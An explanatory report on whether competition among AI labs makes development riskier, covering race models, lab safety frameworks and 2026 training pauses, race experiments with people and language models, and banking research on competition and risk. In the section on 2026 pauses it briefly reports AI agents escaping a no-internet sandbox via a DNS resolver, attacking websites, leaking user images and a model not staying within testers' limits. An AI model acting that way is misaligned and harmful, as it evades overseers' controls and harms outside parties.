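All these probabilities are outputs of a scenario, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent for three racing labs as an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend exactly half their computing power on research. The model can't show that real labs would race this hard, because it assumes they do.

A different starting risk changes the results considerably. If the three labs' risk starts at 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so there is much less to gain than in the main scenario. The contest also matters less. In the main scenario, making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is the first change, but 39 percent if it follows removal of the hazard externality. In the 25 percent scenario, those figures fall to 69 and 20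 percent.

Below a starting risk of about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the hazard externality alone push labs past the 50 percent research share. Gan mentions that surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't quite comparable to the starting risk, because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. But someone who thinks even a full-speed takeoff carries a 10 percent risk can't use the main results.

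The assumption about how hazard changes with the number of labs matters more for antitrust. The main version of the model divides the same total hazard among more labs as their number rises. Gan also tries fixing the hazard per lab, so that each new lab adds its own. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each new rival makes the others slightly more cautious, because every lab has a smaller chance of winning the prize. Total risk still rises in every case tested, up to five labs, because more labs can cause a catastrophe.

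### A new entrant is not a break-up

The fourth lab in Gan's model has its own chips, as a new entrant would, whereas a court that splits a lab in two has to divide the chips it already has. Research speed in the model is proportional to the square root of computing power, so each half would at first move at about 71 percent of the original lab's speed if it devoted the same share of its chips to research. This slowdown would offset some of the extra racing, but Gan does not calculate how much.

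*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to modelling a break-up. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or beat people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the industry's total resources stay the same regardless of the number of firms. Splitting those resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

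They also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

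The effect of extra resources changes at the same point. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is nearly the opposite of breaking firms up, although the paper claims only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

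Polborn, one of the three authors, had earlier reached a different result in *Competitively irresponsible* (2025), which modelled a dangerous contest like the one between the American and German nuclear programmes in 1942. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes everybody less reckless. By that logic, breaking up a monopoly would be a mistake, but splitting one of five labs might do some good. Fewer models reach this result, but the disagreement means that game theory alone can't settle whether more competitors make a race safer or more dangerous.

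The length of the race may matter more than the number of competitors. In the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers who skip safety work move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. If they move 1.5 times as fast and the finish is near, skipping safety prevails unless the risk of a setback exceeds 78 percent. Everyone would be better off playing safe once the risk exceeds 33 percent, so regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. If the finish is far away, steady earnings matter more than the final prize, and careful developers usually do better. Han and colleagues report broadly the same pattern with two developers or several.

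### Audits, restraint and open publication

Gan also uses the racing model to estimate how much the White House Accord's audits could reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, three racing labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, using all the computing power they had left. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4 percent.

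If audits instead made safety research a quarter more productive and labs kept the same speed, the risk would be 63 percent. But labs respond to the added safety by speeding up, which raises the risk to 66 percent.

The fall from 75 to 54 percent is nearly as large as the effect of going from three labs to two, so Gan seems a little harsh in presenting these results as a sign of how little audits can do. The weak point is the assumption that audits would get labs to devote five times as much of their computing power to safety, which the Accord doesn't require.

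Restraint by a single lab also has a limited effect. When one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by breaking it.

How rivals react when one lab slows down slightly depends on the number of labs, N. In Gan's model, rivals that can still change their speed also slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where Π is the prize, and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With four, rivals slow down only if Π is more than eight times B. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly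 leads its competitors to slow down too.

Open publication has a much larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the race. Each lab's research would bring forward every lab's arrival and raise every lab's risk in the same proportion, so a lab deciding for itself would face the same trade-off as the whole industry. The labs would voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set.

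Publication would be much less effective in practice. With a four-month delay, the leader's odds against a rival would still be about 1.35 times higher. Labs could keep their best research private, and foreign competitors would read whatever they published. The model also leaves out the danger that someone uses a published finding to build a weapon, because Gan defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI.

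A common rule written by the labs themselves would pose a legal problem because it would be an agreement between competitors. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. Under this rule, courts weigh their benefits against their harms rather than condemning them outright. The paper supports treating agreements on research speed and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but it does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

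Such an agreement might help customers by leaving labs more computing power to serve them, or hurt customers by delaying better AI models. A theoretical model without prices can't show which effect is larger. The labs would also need to detect cheating, because a lab that secretly sped up while the others complied would still improve its odds of winning.

### Can two firms hold back without a rule?

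Labs that watch each other might slow down without any agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

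The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for the danger of racing ahead from the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to a safe pace, because each does better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, a steady race breaks down, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between these cutoffs, either pattern can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

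At a hazard of 0.9 in this example, both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety, but they can still get stuck in a race. A leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This difference of only 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going. If the leader expected its rival to slow down after catching up, it would slow down instead of racing.

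Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, six months after developing it. If safety requires both firms to advance at half the maximum speed, a firm that secretly advanced at full speed could build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. In the middle range of danger, restraint may therefore survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models inside the labs.

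This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to one another. Real labs can react for years, so the more recent model is probably the better guide to how transparency affects safety.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a separate model by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms can't observe each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. Both models have only two firms, so they can't show how a break-up would affect this restraint, but each additional lab would give the others one more rival to watch.

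### Liability, customers, foreign labs and power

A lab in Gan's model can lose its own future profits but never has to pay for harm to anyone else. Liability law could change that for accidents the lab survives, such as a faulty model that shuts down a hospital's computers. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. Liability could do much less about a catastrophe that bankrupted the lab, since the lab would have little money left to pay the victims.

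Gan's model also leaves out customers who pay for safety. Serving customers uses computing power in the model, but labs do not take the revenue into account. A bank might pay more for an AI model that hackers can't easily hijack, and a lab with a poor reputation could lose that business. Competition would then reward some precautions. It would do less to reward those that only lower the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because a bank that chose a careful lab would still suffer if a careless one caused a disaster.

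Foreign labs complicate any conclusion about American antitrust law. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between two equal players and compares them to the United States and China, while Gan leaves foreign rivals out. If Chinese labs compete for the same prize, a merger of two American labs removes a smaller share of the competition. In Gan's formula, going from three labs to two lowers the hurdle by 3.3 percentage points, but going from six to five lowers it by only about 1.5. A common rule for American labs would have the same problem as restraint by a single lab, because labs outside the rule could keep racing.

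None of these models includes political power as a harm. With a single lab, Gan's hurdle falls to r, the same as under a common rule, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. Monopoly looks so safe because the only danger in the model is an accident, so the 6 percent would stay the same even if the lab's owner used its AI to rig an election.

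## What have competing AI labs done with their safety measures?

The race models predict that labs will often cut back on safety when rivals are close. Frontier labs have had close rivals for some time, so their behaviour can help test this prediction. But new models, new laws and new accidents can also change a lab's safety measures, so the best evidence would be a change with some record that the lab made it because of a rival.

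### Promises that depend on rivals

Most leading labs publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the lab will apply if a model reaches them. Since April 2025, OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

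In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

These two documents are the clearest evidence that rivalry affects safety policy, because the labs wrote the condition down themselves. But they show only what the labs are prepared to do, not that either lab has released a model with weaker safeguards because a rival did.

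The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, finds that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the four labs made their pledges depend on what competitors do. In *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, the Korean journalist 민 (2026) reports that the institute worries each retreat will press other companies to lower their standards.

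There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. A careful lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, and in Gan's model, restraint by a single lab achieves far less than a common rule. A lab could drop its pledge for this reason and still care about safety as much as before, but a lab that only wanted to protect its market share would write the same clause.

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development under some conditions. As the Future of Life Institute points out, these pauses would start only if well-funded labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first. This closely resembles Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in which each firm wants to stop only if its rival does.

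### Shorter tests and longer frameworks

Evidence that labs have already cut safety work is thinner. Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Her sources, who were close to the work, blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, and a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. The report is still valuable because it describes a specific change that her sources attributed to competition.

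The July 2026 employees' letter on competitive pressure is also insider testimony. Employees can see decisions that outsiders can't, but those who sign a letter are not a random sample of the staff.

Outside experts share the concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual, and a less than 10 percent chance with practical safety measures in place. The survey is a good record of what experts fear, but it can't show how any lab has behaved.

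Competition did not prevent labs from adding safety measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, a year of intense competition. Several labs also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But competition may have made labs reluctant to promise to stop development, which is the most expensive safety measure.

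### Why did labs stop training in 2026?

OpenAI nevertheless paused training of its best models twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the July attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

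OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes OpenAI's Mia Glaese as saying that the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

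The improved security failed within weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training again and said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing. These conditions did not depend on what rivals were doing.

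Other labs also paused work or delayed releases. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had put off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits its testers set. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

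A lab that cared only about winning would not have done any of this, so the simplest account of the AI race is wrong. But OpenAI paused after accidents, when it had to worry about lawsuits and angry governments as well. Kahn notes that its agents had also attacked government websites in the United States and Australia and leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

The pauses also may not have set OpenAI back much against its rivals. Anthropic was holding back some of its work at around the same time, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after it announced the first pause. Stopping for six months while its closest rival carried on would test a lab's restraint more.

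Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues more optimistically that customers punish unsafe products, so companies have a commercial reason to be careful without any industry-wide slowdown. Meta's delay fits this argument, but fear of regulators or worry about the model could also explain it. Customers also have little reason to punish a company for harming outsiders such as Hugging Face, the main victim of OpenAI's agents in July.

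Governments caused some of the year's other delays. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The company released the model to the public on 9 July. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model on national security grounds. It also barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos, a ban that ended on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. These delays are poor evidence about competition because the labs did not choose them freely.

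### Do the strongest competitors have the worst safety records?

If competition were the main cause of poor safety, labs in similar competitive positions should have similar safety records. The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough check. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
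|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | No |

The three companies with the best scores are also three of the leaders in capability, which is evidence against the view that the front-runners must be the most reckless. This could be because leaders can afford more safety staff, or because labs further behind cut corners to catch up. Good safety work could also lead to market success by attracting better engineers and more business customers.

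Labs under similar competitive pressure also get quite different safety grades. Meta's best model was almost level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, yet Meta's safety score is half as high. Competitive pressure can't explain that difference, so each company's leaders and history probably matter a great deal.

The scores need careful interpretation. The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. The index partly measures openness, so a secretive lab with good safety work would score badly. Another indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. Mistral, which develops open-weight models, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV.

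Between the last two editions, grades fell for four of the eight companies that had earlier grades and rose for only one. This might be a sign of growing competitive pressure. But the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades even if the labs' practices didn't change.

Nine companies are too few to establish how market position relates to safety. The correlation between the two would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Even a correlation that strong could reflect differences in the companies' size, country, ownership or whether they release their models openly, and nine cases aren't enough to separate these effects. Law doesn't neatly explain the ranking either, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

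The most basic problem is that all of these labs have rivals, so nobody can compare them with a frontier lab that has none. A larger sample wouldn't solve this. It would be more informative to follow one lab over time and compare the testing it planned for a model with the testing it did after a rival announced a launch.

### What people do in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them up, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In all, 340 people finished the experiment. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's earlier choices.

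Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points each round. Against a rival who chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 point for Safe, and against a rival who chose Unsafe, 2 points for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game, so the average race lasted about nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

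Winners could lose everything they had earned from the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of earning nothing from the race. The loser faced no such risk. Different groups played with maximums of 10, 60 and 90 percent.

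Suppose each player sticks to one choice for nine rounds. The expected points are then roughly:

| Own choice | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109 | 61 |
| Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 49 | 27 |
| Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, always playing Unsafe is better than always playing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the better of the two is to match the rival. But a player can also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds, and a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that round creates only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the expected payoff is about 99 points. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a player gains by being just slightly less careful than the other side.

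Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often at 60 percent as at 90 percent, and their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices. The payoffs may explain the first result, since matching the rival makes sense at both levels. People in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, seem to have chosen Unsafe more often, though a caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

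The most consistent finding came from analyses the researchers had not planned. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This pattern resembles what the Future of Life Institute fears about safety pledges.

The experiment gives decent evidence that people copy risky rivals, but only weak evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and even that result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Being ahead seems, if anything, to have made players who had just chosen Unsafe more likely to choose it again.

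The experiment can't show that competition causes risk-taking, because every player had exactly one rival. Testing that would require some people to play alone and others to face two or four opponents. The game also leaves out the harm an unsafe lab can do to others, since an unsafe player endangered only their own winnings. And real labs often can't see how much safety work their rivals are doing, which makes it harder to copy them.

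### What language models do in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) compared seven language models with the human players in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, at 54 percent, but its pattern of play was different. Individual people used a wider range of strategies than most of the models, which stuck to a few.

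The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to the question of whether to break up a lab. Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. Some models' choices varied with their position in the race, but not always in the same way. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of decisions when it was in front and 33 percent when it was last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe more often in front (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent).

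The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but the researchers did not give them the same test. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of how a company's managers would respond to a fourth or fifth competitor.

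## Did competition make banks riskier?

Banks resemble the labs in Gan's model because when a bank fails, its owners lose their future profits, but other people bear much of the damage. Governments have also tightened and loosened limits on competition between banks many times, so economists can compare the results. Banking therefore has the largest body of research on whether competition makes firms take dangerous risks.

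Much of the research on this question concerns franchise value, also called charter value, which is the future profits a firm would lose if it failed. The prospect of losing those profits gives the firm a reason to be careful.

### A bank with little to lose

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) used this idea to explain why serious trouble among US banks began only in the early 1980s, even though deposit insurance had encouraged risk-taking since the 1930s. The government insured deposits for a premium that did not depend on how risky a bank's loans were, and insured depositors had little reason to avoid a reckless bank. Keeley argued that limits on competition had made a banking licence valuable. Once competition reduced that value, banks made riskier loans and held less capital (the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first).

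Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned the argument into a model. Each year a bank sets the interest rate it pays on deposits, then chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble earns more if it succeeds but less on average. If it fails, the bank can't repay its depositors, the insurer covers the shortfall and the regulator closes the bank. The bank stays prudent as long as

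G ≤ (1 − θ)δV.

G is the extra profit the bank expects this year from gambling, θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, δ is the value today of a dollar next year, and V is the franchise value. The right-hand side is the future profit the bank expects to lose by gambling.

Suppose a bank has $100 of deposits and no capital. The prudent investment earns 8 percent for certain. The gamble earns 12 percent with 80 percent probability and otherwise loses 20 percent. On average, the gamble turns $100 into $105.60, compared with $108 for the prudent investment. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the franchise value is ten times the yearly profit.

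| Deposit rate | Yearly profit if prudent | Average yearly profit if gambling | Gain from gambling | Franchise value | Expected loss of franchise value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5.00 | $7.20 | $2.20 | $50 | $9.00 |
| 5% | $3.00 | $5.60 | $2.60 | $30 | $5.40 |
| 7% | $1.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $10 | $1.80 |

As banks compete for deposits, the interest rate they pay rises and the profit from investing prudently shrinks. At 3 and 5 percent the bank has too much to lose by gambling, but above 6.4 percent gambling becomes the better choice, as it is at 7 percent. Competition also raises the gain from gambling, because a bank whose gamble fails never pays the higher interest it promised.

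If the deposit rate is 7 percent and the gamble fails, the bank has $80 and owes $107, so the insurer must pay $27. With a 20 percent chance of failure, that costs the insurer $5.40 a year on average. A premium of $5.40 charged only to gambling banks would make gambling pointless, but the insurer would have to know which banks were gambling. *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* (Matutes and Vives, 2000) compared several insurance arrangements and found that the best regulation depends on the arrangement and on how intensely banks compete.

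### Can regulators restore the caution?

The usual answer is a capital requirement. Suppose the owners of the 7 percent bank must add $10 of their own money, which could have earned 12 percent elsewhere, to the $100 of deposits. The gain from gambling falls from $3 to $1.16, because a failed gamble now costs them their $10 as well. But the capital earns only 8 percent in the prudent investment, so the requirement lowers the bank's profits and cuts its franchise value from $10 to $6. The expected loss of franchise value is then $1.08, slightly less than the $1.16 gain, so the bank still gambles. A $12 requirement would stop it if the deposit rate stayed at 7 percent.

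Hellmann and colleagues point out that the second effect can outweigh the first, so that more capital makes gambling more attractive if owners care enough about the future. In this example, that happens when a dollar next year is worth more than about 96 cents to them today. Repullo later studied the same two effects in a different model of competition and was less worried, because banks in that model recover the cost of capital by paying depositors less, so their franchise value does not change.

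Hellmann and colleagues favour combining a capital requirement with a ceiling on deposit rates. A ceiling of 6.4 percent would keep the bank in the example prudent without any capital. Limiting the number of banks would raise franchise values too, but each remaining bank could still offer a slightly higher rate, take deposits from its rivals and gamble with them. A ceiling directly prevents banks from offering that higher rate.

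The United States had such a ceiling on deposit rates, known as Regulation Q, with mixed results. Banks that couldn't compete on interest competed with free toasters, extra branches and advertising, which used up some of the profit that was supposed to make them careful. Savers can also move their money into investment funds that have no ceiling.

The repeal of Regulation Q came before the savings and loan crisis, in which many American mortgage lenders failed. Hellmann and colleagues cite estimated losses of $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of GDP. Competition was not solely to blame. Governments that open their banking markets often let banks make new kinds of investment at the same time, without strengthening supervision. Hellmann and colleagues think competition, the new investments and the failure to strengthen supervision all contributed to the East Asian crises of the 1990s.

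### When the borrower takes the risk

Keeley's theory is about competition for deposits, but banks also compete to make loans. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that competition for loans can make banks safer. A bank with few competitors charges high interest, and a borrower who owes a lot of interest has more reason to take risks.

Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one pays $120 for certain. The risky one has a 60 percent chance of paying $130 and otherwise pays nothing, in which case the business defaults. At 4 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business $16, and the risky one leaves it $15.60 on average. At 8 percent, the safe project leaves $12 and the risky one $13.20, so the business chooses the risky project. The higher rate reduces the average profit from the risky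 project by less because the business pays the interest only if that project succeeds.

A bank that understood this particular borrower would never charge more than 5 percent, the rate at which the two projects are equally attractive. But in Boyd and de Nicoló's model, borrowers change their behaviour gradually, so a bank with market power will accept somewhat riskier borrowers in return for more interest. Adding banks to the model lowers loan rates and makes both borrowers and banks safer.

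This is the competition-stability theory, and Keeley's is the competition-fragility theory. The two are compatible, since a bank can face both kinds of pressure at once. *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) combined the effect on borrowers with an effect on the bank's interest income. Boyd and de Nicoló had assumed that a bank's loans either all succeed or all fail. In practice some borrowers repay while others default, and the interest from the good loans helps cover the losses on the bad ones. Lower loan rates reduce that interest, so the bank has less to cover its losses with.

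A bank's interest margin can be a thin cushion against defaults. A bank with no capital might pay 3 percent on its deposits and recover half of every bad loan. If it charges borrowers 8 percent, it can survive defaults on up to 8.6 percent of its loans. If competition pushes the rate down to 4 percent, defaults on 1.9 percent of its loans will ruin it. To compensate, the lower rate would have to make borrowers much less likely to default.

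Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the relationship between competition and the risk of bank failure is generally U-shaped. When a monopoly bank charges very high rates, the first few competitors make it safer, because borrowers take fewer risks and margins are still comfortable. After some point, each additional competitor makes failure more likely. The theory does not predict where a real market lies on the curve, so the same reform could have opposite effects in two countries without refuting it.

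A bank can also become more careful and still be more likely to fail. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, banks with thin margins may choose safer loans because they are closer to failure. But the thin margins raise the risk of failure by more than the safer loans reduce it, and banks also have less reason to build up spare capital. Evidence that competition made banks choose safer loans would therefore not by itself show that it made the banks less likely to fail.

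### What happened when competition increased

Keeley tested his theory using data on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He estimated the value of their charters by dividing the market value of their assets by the value in their accounts, since investors pay extra for a bank they expect to earn unusually high profits. This ratio fell when states relaxed their limits on bank expansion. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners could lose money if the bank failed. This is good evidence for the theory, although good management could also give a bank both a high market value and a low risk of failure, regardless of competition.

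Jiang, Levine and Lin dealt with this problem more convincingly in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017). During the 1980s and early 1990s, American states opened their markets to banks from other states at different times and often to different partners. A bank near a newly admitted state could expect more new competitors than a bank on the far side of its own state. They used these differences to estimate how much added competition each bank faced, which let them compare banks in the same state and year. More competition made banks riskier. It also lowered their profits and charter values and led them to relax their lending standards, as the franchise value theory predicts.

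In contrast, Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* that loan losses fell sharply after American states let banks open branches statewide, apparently because better banks grew at the expense of weaker ones. The two findings can both be true. A bank with branches statewide depends less on one town's economy, and competition may drive out bad lenders while also encouraging the remaining banks to take more risk.

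*How does competition affect bank risk-taking?* (Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina, 2013) tested the U-shape in Spain, measuring competition in two ways. Measures of market concentration gave some support to Martinez-Miera and Repullo's curve, in both the loan and deposit markets. The second measure was the Lerner index, the gap between a firm's price and the cost of supplying one more unit, divided by the price. A bank that charges 6 percent for a loan that costs it 4 percent has a Lerner index of one third. On this measure, banks with more market power took less risk, as Keeley would expect, but only in the loan market.

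The Spanish results also changed between drafts. The 2010 working paper, *How does competition impact bank risk-taking?*, found that the standard measures of concentration had no effect on risk, while the published version found the curve. A pattern that depends on how researchers set up the analysis deserves less confidence than one that appears either way, though this doesn't make the later result wrong.

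The main evidence for the opposite theory is *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007), which examined about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. In both samples, banks in less concentrated markets had a lower risk of failure. But the American sample covers only one year, and concentration is a weak measure of competition. Causation could also run the other way, because rivals often buy banks that have failed or are close to failing, which makes the market more concentrated.

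These studies favour Keeley's theory for the United States in the years of deregulation, where the research designs are strongest, but they do not establish that it holds generally.

### Banks too big to fail

If profits make a bank careful, the largest and most profitable banks should be the most careful, unless people expect the government to save them.

In 1984 Continental Illinois, then one of the largest American banks, ran out of money. Regulators rescued it and protected every depositor, including those with deposits far above the insurance limit. A senior regulator then told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail, a policy that became known as "too big to fail".

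In the earlier example, a bank paying 5 percent on deposits stayed prudent because gambling would gain it $2.60 but cost it $5.40 in expected franchise value. Now suppose the owners see more than about a 52 percent chance that the government would rescue the bank after a failed gamble and let them keep it. The expected loss is then smaller than the gain, so they will gamble. At a deposit rate of 3 percent, where the bank is more profitable, that chance would have to be above about 76 percent. A merger that makes a bank more profitable can therefore still make it more reckless if it raises the chance of a rescue enough.

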